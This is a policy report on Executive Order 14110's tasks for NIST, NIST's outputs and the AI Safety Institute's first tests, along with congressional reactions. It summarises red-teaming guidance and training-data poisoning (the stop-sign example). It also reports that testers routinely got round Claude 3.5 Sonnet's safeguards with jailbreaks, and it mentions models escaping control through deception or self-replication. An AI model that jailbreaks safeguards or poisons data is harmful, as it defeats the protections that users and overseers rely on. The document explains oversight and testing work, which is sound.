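# Executive Order 14110's assignments to NIST and the House Science Committee's response

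## What the order required of NIST

Executive Order 14110 set deadlines for federal work on artificial intelligence (AI) in areas including visas, hospitals and biological weapons. President Joe Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. An executive order tells agencies how to use powers and money they already have. It cannot appropriate funds, and Biden's order made its tasks "subject to the availability of appropriations". The order, titled *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It assigned much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory that develops measurements and voluntary standards and does not regulate companies.

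### NIST and the law behind its AI work

NIST's role in AI rests on a statute older than the order. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 became law on January 1, 2021, as part of that year's defense authorization bill. (NIST's list of its AI mandates puts the date a year too early.) The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the act as arguably the most expansive AI law Congress had passed, and found that no federal law had set up broad authority to regulate AI.

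The act's section on NIST, now in the U.S. Code, gave the agency two years to develop "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". It also directs NIST to "support" standards, "advance" guidelines and take part in the private bodies that write technical standards. The section does not let NIST inspect developers, license models or fine anyone, and it bars the framework from requiring the use of a particular product. A company that ignores a NIST guide therefore breaks no law unless another authority makes the guide compulsory.

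NIST published the result, the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), in January 2023, after 18 months of work. It is a general guide for organizations that want to find, measure and reduce the risks of AI they build or use. "The framework is intended for voluntary use," NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, said at the launch, according to the trade outlet MeriTalk. Biden's order, signed nine months later, made the framework the basis for a new guide to generative AI, part of the rules for federal agencies, and a guide for American diplomacy on technical standards.

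The same act authorized $64 million for NIST's AI work in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $93.7 million in fiscal 2025. An authorization permits a program and suggests a funding level, but only a separate appropriation provides the money. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) writes authorizations and does not set yearly funding. The committee lists NIST by name in its jurisdiction, and the U.S. Code requires NIST's director to keep both it and the Senate Commerce Committee "fully and currently informed" of everything NIST does. The House Science Committee can also question NIST's leaders and rewrite the law they work under. But a president can add to NIST's workload without asking the committee first, as Biden did with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023.

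### The assignments

Some sections of the order name NIST, directing the Secretary of Commerce to act "through the Director" of NIST. Others name only the Secretary, who passed the work to NIST. The table distinguishes between the two. Deadlines are counted from October 30, 2023. Where a deadline depended on an earlier document, it is calculated as if that document was issued on its due date. OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agency management and spending.

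| Section | Task | Deadline | Calendar date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Given to NIST by name** | | | |
| 4.1(a)(i)(A) | Companion to the AI RMF for generative AI | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(B) | Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.1(a)(i)(C) | Launch of an initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
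| 4.1(a)(ii) | Red-teaming guidelines; testbeds, with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 4.4(b)(ii) | Start of work with industry on screening orders for synthetic DNA | 180 days | April 27, 2024 |
| 9(b) | Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy | 365 days | October 29, 2024 |
| 10.1(d)(i) | Guidelines and tools to help agencies apply minimum risk practices | 90 days after OMB's guidance | June 26, 2024 |
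| **Given to the Secretary of Commerce** | | | |
| 4.5(a) | Report on ways to label, trace and detect synthetic content | 240 days | June 26, 2024 |
| 4.5(b) | Guidance on the same subject | 180 days after the report | December 23, 2024 |
| 11(b)(i) | Plan for global engagement on AI standards | 270 days | July 26, 2024 |
| 11(b)(ii) | Report to the president on action under the plan | 180 days after the plan | January 22, 2025 |

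The order required NIST to finish some tasks but only to start others. By July 26, 2024, NIST had to develop the two companion guides, but for benchmarks it had only to launch "an initiative", with a focus on abilities that could do harm, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity. NIST also had to start work on screening by companies that make genetic material to order, which means checking the order and the customer before shipping anything dangerous. The order gave NIST 180 days to begin talking with the industry but set no date for finishing. The talks were to cover specifications for screening, management of databases of worrying sequences, and ways to check that a supplier's system works.

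The order defines red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Testers often act as adversaries and try to draw out harmful or discriminatory answers, unforeseen behavior or signs that someone could misuse the system. NIST's guidelines were to help developers do this testing themselves, but did not cover AI inside national security systems. The testbeds are facilities for rigorous and repeatable tests. Congress had already given NIST's director permission in August 2022 to set them up.

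Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that lets an agency share information about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a particular member. Synthetic content is text, images, audio or video that algorithms have generated or significantly altered. Commerce's report on synthetic content had to cover watermarks and other labels, detection methods, and ways to stop generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

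NIST (2025) listed a synthetic-content report and a document on AI standards among its products under the order, although the order assigned both to the Secretary of Commerce without naming NIST. Other Commerce work went elsewhere in the department. Biden assigned a study of models with freely downloadable weights to its communications office, and the compulsory reports from AI developers went to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), better known for export controls.

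### Red-team results and the Defense Production Act

Section 4.2 of the order created a duty to report and tied part of that duty to NIST's red-teaming guidelines, although no developer had to use the guidelines.

Under section 4.1(a)(ii), NIST was to write the guidelines. Under section 4.2(a)(i)(C), the Secretary of Commerce was to require developers of the most powerful models to report how each model performed in red-team tests "based on guidance developed by NIST", and what they had done to improve the results. The Secretary had 90 days, until January 28, 2024, to impose this requirement, but NIST had 270 days to write the guidance. Until the guidance existed, a developer was to report any red-teaming it had already done on four subjects: whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use; could discover and exploit software flaws; could use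 software or tools to influence real or virtual events; and could copy or spread itself.

Developers also had to report their training plans, who held the model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's output), and how they protected training and the weights from theft and tampering. They did not have to pass a test or get permission before releasing a model. A company whose model did badly in every test could have complied by accurately reporting the results and anything it had done in response.

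The duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning without human labels), with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

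That definition is hard to apply before a model exists, because nobody yet knows what the model can do, so the order substituted a threshold that a developer can calculate in advance. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The usual approximation for the computing that a language model needs is

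operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to run each token through the model, and four more to work out how the parameters should change. Take a model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. That gives 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26, just above the line. Halve the parameters, keep the text, and the total is 6 × 10^25, which is below it. With 20 trillion tokens the line falls at about 830 billion parameters.

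Owners of large computing clusters also had to report if the machines sat in one data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the other threshold, 10^26 operations, in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Real training runs reach only part of the theoretical speed, so about a month is more realistic.

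Biden relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA) for the power to demand any of this. The DPA is a Korean War law that lets the president take broad action to prepare American industry for the national defense. Section 705 allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industrial capacity. Presidents had already delegated that authority to Commerce, and Commerce to BIS. In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (2024), an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Charlie Bullock pointed out that the government had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries. BIS had surveyed the AI industry once before, in 1994, but open-ended reporting was new. Bullock thought it was lawful because nothing in the act limits such surveys to a single round and its definition of national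 defense is very wide, but several prominent Republicans disagreed.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

BIS first used a familiar tool, sending a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. It needed a regulation to collect this information regularly, and proposed one in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, with comments due by October 11.

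Under the proposal, a company would email BIS every quarter if it planned, within six months, to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a large cluster. BIS would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them, then seven days for any follow-up. After reporting, a company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm that in each of the next seven quarters. BIS estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year and the number of companies above the thresholds at "between zero and 15". It also proposed raising the network speed in the cluster definition to 300 gigabits per second, and left biological models to a separate survey.

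The proposed rule also changed NIST's role. The order covered red-team results "based on guidance developed by NIST", while the proposed rule covered results in "relevant AI red-team testing", and the notice does not mention NIST at all. BIS also added a category that was not on the order's list, for other information on safety, reliability or national security risks. The duty to report would have been broader and no longer tied to NIST's guidance. BIS gave no reason for omitting NIST. It may have wanted the results of every relevant test, whichever method a company had used.

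The leading laboratories did not object to reporting in principle. Bullock found that Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer, while OpenAI wanted standardized questions limited to national security. Bullock expected BIS to adopt some amended version soon, unless the next administration changed course.

*Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, explains that the Biden administration left office without publishing a final reporting rule. Trump's freeze on new regulations then stopped the proposal pending review. The law firm Mintz (2025) still described it as pending on January 24, 2025, and thought the new administration might choose not to finalize it. So developers answered a compulsory survey only once, six months before NIST's guidance was due. The order's link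 between that guidance and a legal duty to report seems never to have taken effect.

### Critical infrastructure and federal agencies

Section 4.3 created a slower way for NIST's work to become legally binding. By April 27, 2024, the Secretary of Homeland Security was to incorporate the AI RMF, "as appropriate", into safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure owners and operators. Once those guidelines were complete, the president's national security adviser and the OMB director had 240 days to coordinate the agencies that oversee such infrastructure. The agencies were to "develop and take steps" toward mandating the guidelines, or suitable parts of them, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". If Homeland Security finished the guidelines on its deadline, the 240 days would end on December 23, 2024, four weeks before the order was revoked.

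In principle, this could have reached far more businesses than the reporting duty, which affected fifteen companies at most, but it was much weaker because the order itself mandated nothing. Each agency would have needed existing authority over its sector to impose requirements, and would normally have had to go through rulemaking. The order only encouraged independent regulators, over which the president has less control, to consider doing the same. The AI RMF would have legally bound a power company or a hospital only after these steps, and only in the parts that officials had kept at two stages where the order let them act "as appropriate".

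For the government's own use of AI the path was short, because a president can direct most federal agencies without a new statute. Section 10.1(b) gave OMB until March 28, 2024 to issue guidance to agencies, including "required minimum risk-management practices" for AI that affects people's rights or safety. The drafters listed practices drawn from the AI RMF and from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, an earlier White House document:

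- consulting the public
- assessing the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discriminatory effects
- giving people notice that an agency is using AI
- monitoring systems after deployment
- offering human review and a remedy when a decision goes against someone

NIST then had 90 days to supply guidelines and tools for putting these into practice. National security systems were exempt.

This was the order's firmest requirement that drew on NIST's work, though it bound agencies and not companies. It might still have affected vendors. OMB was to recommend how agencies should apply the minimum practices to AI they bought, and to develop a way to align contracts with the guidance, so parts of the AI RMF could have appeared in federal contracts with companies that had never read it.

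### The institute that the order does not mention

Two days after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department announced an AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST to test advanced models and write guidance on them. The order never uses the phrase "Safety Institute". The closest thing in it is the "Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board" in section 4.3(a)(v), a committee to advise the Secretary of Homeland Security on critical infrastructure. The order also calls for new National AI Research Institutes, but those belong to the National Science Foundation.

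Americans for Responsible Innovation also concluded in January 2025 that Commerce had created the AISI under authority it already held, and that the institute's work helped carry out the order's instructions on guidelines and standards. The group had campaigned for Congress to authorize the AISI, so it had an interest in separating the institute from an order Trump had just revoked, but the order's text supports its conclusion. Because the order had not created the AISI, revoking the order did not abolish the institute.

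## What NIST delivered and how the AI Safety Institute began

On July 26, 2024, 270 days after Biden signed the order, NIST reached the deadline for most of its work and released five products. Three were final versions of documents it had published as drafts on April 29. The other two were a new software package called Dioptra and a first draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful models. The White House emphasized that the agencies had met the deadline, according to Inside Global Tech (2024), a blog by the law firm Covington. NIST had clearly met it for the three final documents. But the misuse guidance was NIST's main answer to the assignment on red-teaming, and the order had told NIST to "establish" guidelines within 270 days, which is more than releasing a draft for comment.

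The table shows how far NIST had got with each assignment when Trump revoked the order.

| Assignment | Product and date | Status on January 20, 2025 | On time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI RMF | Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), July 26, 2024 | Final | Yes |
| Companion on secure software | SP 800-218A, July 26, 2024 | Final | Yes |
| Global standards plan | AI 100-5, July 26, 2024 | Final | Yes |
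| Initiative on evaluating AI | Generative AI challenge, April 29, 2024; ARIA program, May 28, 2024 | Launched | Yes |
| Testbeds | Dioptra, July 26, 2024 | Released | Partly |
| Red-teaming guidelines | AI 800-1, July 26, 2024 and January 15, 2025 | Second draft | Draft only |
| Work on screening synthetic DNA | Agreement with a research consortium, February 16, 2024 | Under way | Yes |
| Synthetic content report | AI 100-4, November 20, 2024 | Final | Public report five months late |
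| Differential privacy guidelines | SP 800-226, December 11, 2023 | Draft | Draft only |

SP 800-218A extends NIST's existing guide to writing secure software. It deals largely with poisoned training data, because an attacker who alters that data can change a model's behavior without touching the code. *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools*, NIST's July 26 announcement, says developers should check their data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. Dioptra lets users attack a model and measure how much worse it performs. NIST gave the example of doctored data that makes a model mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The software is free, and small companies or agencies could use it to check a developer's claims. But Dioptra is only one tool, and the order had called for testing environments developed with the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation.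 The foundation started its own test-bed program on July 23.

The standards plan, AI 100-5, identifies more than a dozen topics that need international standards, including basic terminology and ways to measure performance. Commerce's report to the president on carrying out the plan was due on January 22, 2025, two days after the order was revoked.

For the initiative on evaluating AI, NIST announced a generative AI challenge and then launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's status page *Launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks* described ARIA as "sociotechnical" testing, which looks at how people use a system as well as what the system can do. This satisfied the instruction to launch an initiative, but it did not closely match the order's stated focus on dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, which the AI Safety Institute took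 up later in the year.

### The late and unfinished work

On synthetic content, NIST wrote a memo for the Secretary of Commerce to send to the White House. NIST's *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110* (2024), a status sheet dated October 9, shows that the agency was still finalizing the full report, AI 100-4, more than three months after the deadline. NIST published it on November 20. Commerce may have met the deadline if the memo counts as the report that the order required, but the sheet gives no date for the memo. It is unclear whether NIST issued the guidance that was to follow the report 180 days later. NIST called AI 100-4 its "first synthetic content guidance report", and an archived copy of its web page on the assignments, *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, lists no second one.

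NIST published a draft on differential privacy more than ten months before the deadline but did not finish the final version. The October sheet said the final version would come "soon". The archived page, which NIST updated after November 20, still lists only the draft.

NIST started its DNA screening work on time, announcing an agreement with a nonprofit research consortium in February 2024. Another assignment, the guidelines and tools for agencies' minimum risk practices, seems to have had no public follow-up. NIST left it off the list of responsibilities on the archived page and named no product that fulfilled it. NIST may have thought that the AI RMF and the new profile already met the need.

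### How the Generative AI Profile works

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), subtitled *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, is the most substantial thing NIST finished under the order. It defines 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and then suggests just over 200 actions. The risks are:

- **CBRN information:** easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
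- **Confabulation:** false content that a system presents with confidence
- **Dangerous, violent or hateful content:** including encouragement of self-harm or crime
- **Data privacy:** leaks or unauthorized use of personal data
- **Environmental impacts:** mainly from the computing that models need
- **Harmful bias or homogenization:** discrimination, uneven performance between groups, or outputs that are too much alike
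- **Human-AI configuration:** people relying on a system too much, avoiding it without reason or becoming emotionally entangled with it
- **Information integrity:** easier production of misinformation and disinformation
- **Information security:** easier hacking, and new ways to attack AI systems themselves
- **Intellectual property:** copying of protected work or exposure of trade secrets
- **Obscene or abusive content:** including sexual images of children, and of adults who did not consent
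- **Value chain and component integration:** outside data, models or software that nobody vetted properly

The actions follow the four functions of the AI RMF. "Govern" covers an organization's policies and who is responsible for what. "Map" covers working out where and how people will use a system and what could go wrong. "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "manage" covers deciding what to do about the risks and doing it. Every action has a code and one or more tags for the risks it addresses. MS-2.5-003, for example, is the third suggested action under part 2.5 of "measure".

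NIST used the term "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, a word that some commenters had told NIST makes software sound human. It defined confabulation as "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead users, and included answers that contradict the prompt or the system's own earlier statements. Confabulation happens because a language model predicts the next token from patterns in its training data, and a likely sentence may be false. One of NIST's examples is a faulty summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

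A hospital that wanted to use such a summarizer could look up the tag. It would find advice under "govern" to set minimum performance thresholds and review them before deciding whether to deploy the system (GV-1.3-002). The advice under "measure" is to verify the sources and citations in the system's output (MS-2.5-003) and to observe the system in real-world conditions, where problems may appear that a controlled test misses (MS-4.2-002). The advice under "manage" is to monitor the system after deployment and check that the monitoring works (MG-4.1-002), and to keep a record of errors and near-misses (MG-4.3-002).

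NIST tagged 18 actions for confabulation: three under "govern", ten under "measure", five under "manage" and none under "map". There is an action on fact-checking under "map", MP-2.3-003, but NIST tagged it only for information integrity. A hospital searching for the confabulation tag would therefore miss the action most obviously suited to its problem.

The profile's larger limitation is that it contains no thresholds of its own. The hospital learns that it should have a maximum error rate, but not what the rate should be or how many summaries to check. That is probably unavoidable in a voluntary guide for every industry. NIST also acknowledged the limits of testing, warning that good scores on professional exams written for humans do not guarantee that a system is reliable in that profession. It covered only risks with empirical evidence as of mid-2024, leaving out speculative risks from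 more advanced future systems. On biological weapons, it cited studies in which language models had given minimal help beyond what an ordinary search engine provides.

### The misuse guidance and the red-teaming assignment

AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), is narrower and more demanding. It covers only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and abusive sexual imagery, and is written mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It lists seven objectives and practices for meeting each one, all of them voluntary.

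Much of the work comes before the model exists. A developer should list the people who might misuse the model and what they might do, then estimate its abilities from those of similar existing models. It should also decide what level of risk is unacceptable and consider theft, because someone who steals the weights can bypass every safeguard on the company's website. If security is not good enough for the planned model, the developer should adjust or halt development.

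Before release, the developer should measure the model's dangerous capabilities and have a red team try to get past the safeguards. It should deploy the model only if the remaining risk is within its limits, preferably with a margin of safety, since attackers will keep learning after release. A developer that publishes the model's weights has far fewer ways to monitor or respond to misuse.

After releasing a model, the developer should watch for misuse while protecting users' privacy, and plan how to respond, for example by restricting access. The institute also recommended protecting employees who report problems, promising not to sue researchers who act in good faith, paying bounties for discovered flaws and publishing regular transparency reports.

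The advice on red-teaming is the part closest to the order's assignment. Before concluding that misuse is unlikely, a developer should verify that a well-resourced red team has failed to achieve it. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wanted outside experts with no conflicting incentives, a goal fixed beforehand, and at least as much information as an attacker would have. If the team has less time or skill than a real attacker, the developer should make the task easier or account for the gap when interpreting the result.

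The draft did much of what the order asked, but only for misuse. The order's definition of red-teaming also includes looking for discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior, and the draft expressly leaves out bias, discrimination and hallucination. The Generative AI Profile partly addresses these omissions with an appendix on red-teaming in general, which discusses when to use experts, members of the public or both. Neither document gives developers a standard set of tests to run.

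Commenters wanted different changes to the draft. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, praised it in *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) but wanted additions, including a mechanism for reporting incidents and attention to systems made of several interacting AI agents. The Software & Information Industry Association thought the institute was asking for things nobody yet knew how to do, and suggested that it label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking.

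The institute published a second draft on January 15, 2025. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, more than 70 experts had commented on the first. The new draft puts more weight on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. It also includes roles for cloud providers, app stores and others in the supply chain, and better accommodates developers of open models. Its long appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse bring it closer to the "procedures and processes" that the order had asked for.

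In other places the institute softened its advice. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) no longer has a separate practice of setting an unacceptable level of risk. Instead, it advises developers to match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider their risk tolerance as they do so. It treats a red team's independence, which the first draft had told developers to rely on, as one factor to consider in choosing the team's members. A footnote moves partway toward SIIA's position by conceding that, given the state of the science, developers might not be able to meet every objective in full. Comments were open until March 15, 2025. Trump revoked the order five days after the draft appeared, so the guidance on which developers were supposed to base their red-team reports never became final while the order was in force.

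### The institute's first year

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, before it had a director or a published plan. The next day, NIST invited outside organizations to join a consortium that would help develop tools for measuring and improving AI safety. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's director on February 7, 2024. Although the order does not mention the institute, NIST wrote in the Generative AI Profile that it had set up the institute and the consortium "to continue the efforts set in motion by the E.O."

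The institute released a vision paper on May 21, 2024, setting out its philosophy, mission and strategic goals. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, asked why the paper had taken more than six months from the institute's announcement. In written answers for the committee's 2024 hearing, *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, NIST said that the paper had come about three months after the institute's director was appointed, and that she had needed the time to build a team and consult others. NIST also said that the institute would pilot tests of the most advanced models before their release.

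NIST could not compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, so the tests depended on agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) would also help give the companies feedback on safety. The American and British governments had agreed in April to develop tests together. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the British had already tested an earlier Claude model before its release.

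### The first published tests

The American and British institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model on November 19, 2024, four weeks after Anthropic had released the model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had given Anthropic their initial findings before the release. They compared the model with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* includes these scores:

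| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 40 public cybersecurity challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the best human result (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |

In most of these tests the model worked as an agent. It received a task and some software tools, then repeatedly chose an action and saw the result until it succeeded or ran out of steps. The small differences mean little. On the American cybersecurity test the gap is one challenge out of 40, and with so few challenges the standard error is about seven percentage points. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) adds that the testers had tuned their agents specifically for the two Claude models, which would tend to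 favor Claude in the comparison. However, they spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might have got better results from Claude.

The American team tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. The British institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

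The clearest result was that testers could bypass the model's safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. The British testers added their own jailbreaks and found that they could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness. They called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat the report as a judgment on whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". The institutes had tested a few areas for a limited time, and a company may have other protections against misuse.

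In October and November the two institutes also tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that was already public, with their counterpart in Singapore. They used well-known benchmarks, including one that covers 14 languages. NIST acknowledged that some of the benchmarks revealed little because models already scored so well on them, but the aim was to practice testing together.

The second unreleased model to be tested was OpenAI's o1, which was released on December 5, 2024, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biology, cybersecurity and software development, but not safeguards, where Claude had its most troubling result. OpenAI, like Anthropic, received the initial findings before release. OpenAI mentioned in its own safety report that the two institutes had tested a version of o1, but did not include their results.

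## How Republicans and Democrats on the committee responded

Leaders of both parties on the House Science Committee wanted NIST to work on AI. Their committee had written the 2020 law directing it to do so, and Frank Lucas, the Republican chairman, often described the AI RMF as the right way to manage AI's risks. Lucas and Zoe Lofgren of California, the senior Democrat, disagreed about how much the White House should do before Congress had legislated, and about what was straining NIST. But they agreed that much AI safety research was poor, and they wrote to NIST together about it in December 2023.

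### White House guidance and the AI RMF

Lucas criticized White House AI policy nine months before Biden signed the order. In January 2023, he and James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). OSTP had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, while NIST was still finishing the AI RMF. According to MeriTalk, Lucas and Comer wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with the framework "in numerous instances", including on how to define AI and what makes a system trustworthy. They asked OSTP 17 questions, including whom it had worked with and what it wanted the Blueprint to achieve.

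Prabhakar replied in a letter that "these documents are not contradictory," according to FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin*. She pointed out that the Blueprint does not define AI, because it covers the broader category of "automated systems". The two offices had also worked together. Alondra Nelson, a senior OSTP official, had said at the launch of the AI RMF that NIST "was at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint (*Remarks for Dr. Alondra Nelson*, 2023).

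Prabhakar was right about the definition, but a company that used simple software to screen job applicants could still fall under the Blueprint and outside the AI RMF. Lucas told FedScoop that any discrepancies "can create confusion for industry". Both documents were voluntary, so the confusion could not put a company in breach of either. It mattered more for federal agencies once Biden's order required OMB to draw their mandatory minimum practices from both.

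Lucas returned to the subject on October 18, 2023, twelve days before the order, at a hearing that two of his subcommittees held on managing AI risks. In remarks published by House Science Committee Republicans, he warned that "rushing to regulate this technology" could harm innovation and American leadership. He complained that the White House was issuing "reports, bills of rights, and executive orders somewhat haphazardly" instead of building on NIST's framework. He also criticized senators for meeting technology companies in private. He did not oppose all regulation, but he wanted Congress to know first what tools and resources it needed, and to develop any new requirements "methodically and openly".

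The order partly satisfied him, because much of NIST's new work extended the AI RMF. But the order also set short deadlines and created a reporting requirement that Congress had never debated.

### Objections to the Defense Production Act

Republicans on the Science Committee seem to have said little in public about the requirement that developers of the most powerful models tell the Commerce Department about their training plans and safety tests. The clearest objection came from Jay Obernolte of California, who chaired the committee's investigations subcommittee, when he questioned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) includes excerpts from the exchange, chosen by the foundation, which opposed the requirement.

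Obernolte said that Congress had meant the DPA for securing munitions in wartime, but that the country was not at war and AI developers "have nothing to do with our defense supply chain". Raimondo answered that defense now depends on technology such as AI, semiconductors, satellites and drones. Presidents had used the act outside wartime. Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) noted that Trump used it when COVID-19 struck, both to restrict exports of medical goods and to increase production of critical supplies. That example counters Obernolte's point about war, but it concerns the supply of goods, which a reporting duty does not increase.

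Other House panels made sharper objections. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Washington Republican who chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, said in November 2023 that the order imposed "unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burdens", according to FedScoop's *House Energy & Commerce Chair Critiques Biden’s AI Executive Order* (2023). At the same hearing, Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, defended the reporting requirements as a way to manage national and economic security risks. A month later, McMorris Rodgers said the use of the DPA "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, a Commerce Department adviser, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise", according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). The order's text supports Khan, because a company that had reported did not have to wait for an answer before releasing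 its model. McMorris Rodgers may have been thinking of approval requirements that a later administration could add to the reporting.

Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, went further on March 21, 2024. She chaired an Oversight subcommittee on technology, and the transcript of her hearing is the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). Mace called the use of the act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", and cited a letter in which 20 state attorneys general had told Raimondo much the same. One of her witnesses, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, set out the legal argument in three steps:

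1. The DPA deals with threats to the country's ability to supply what it needs for defense and disaster recovery, and the United States already led the world in supplying AI.
2. Even if there had been a shortage, reporting to the government would not produce any more AI.
3. The president could not use the act to get ahead of Congress, which was considering 28 bills on AI.

The first two steps rely on the assumption that the act is only about increasing production. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked whether the government had ever used it to extract information from companies. Chilson and another witness, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, knew of no case before Biden's order. The government had done so many times, including in the 1994 survey of the AI industry, and only the duty to keep reporting was new. A third witness, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, said companies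 would have to submit to "government-run red teaming", but the order only required them to report the results of their tests.

Mace's doubt that Commerce could protect the "crown jewel secrets" of AI companies was harder to dismiss, since hackers had broken into Raimondo's own email account the year before. Mace cited a warning by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution that the reports could give foreign adversaries a "target list". The order required developers to explain how they protected their model weights, so Commerce would have held descriptions of several laboratories' defenses in one place. Nicol Turner Lee, also of Brookings, was the only witness Democrats had invited. When asked whether the department could keep such data from China, she said "Yes" but did not explain how.

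Democrats mostly defended the order by pointing to Congress's record. Gerald Connolly of Virginia said that Congress had passed 31 laws since January 2023, half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills had become law. When one branch of government fails to act, he argued, it "creates a vacuum" that the others have to fill. Turner Lee said that Biden had turned to the DPA because Congress had not legislated. Congress's inaction explains Biden's decision to act, but it did not give him any new authority to do so. The better defense was section 705 of the DPA, which lets the president collect information.

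Republicans and Democrats both said they wanted legislation. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican who thought the order had made the problem worse, conceded that "maybe we should get our act together". Connolly thought Congress was unlikely to pass any of the bills before its term ended.

### Lofgren's conditional support

Lofgren had made a similar point on the day Biden signed the order. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Reacts to Biden Administration Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2023), she called the order "a great step forward" and said it built on two of the committee's laws, the National AI Initiative Act and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. But she also wanted Congress to fund the research and standards the order described, and to consider "further regulations to protect Americans against demonstrable harms from AI systems".

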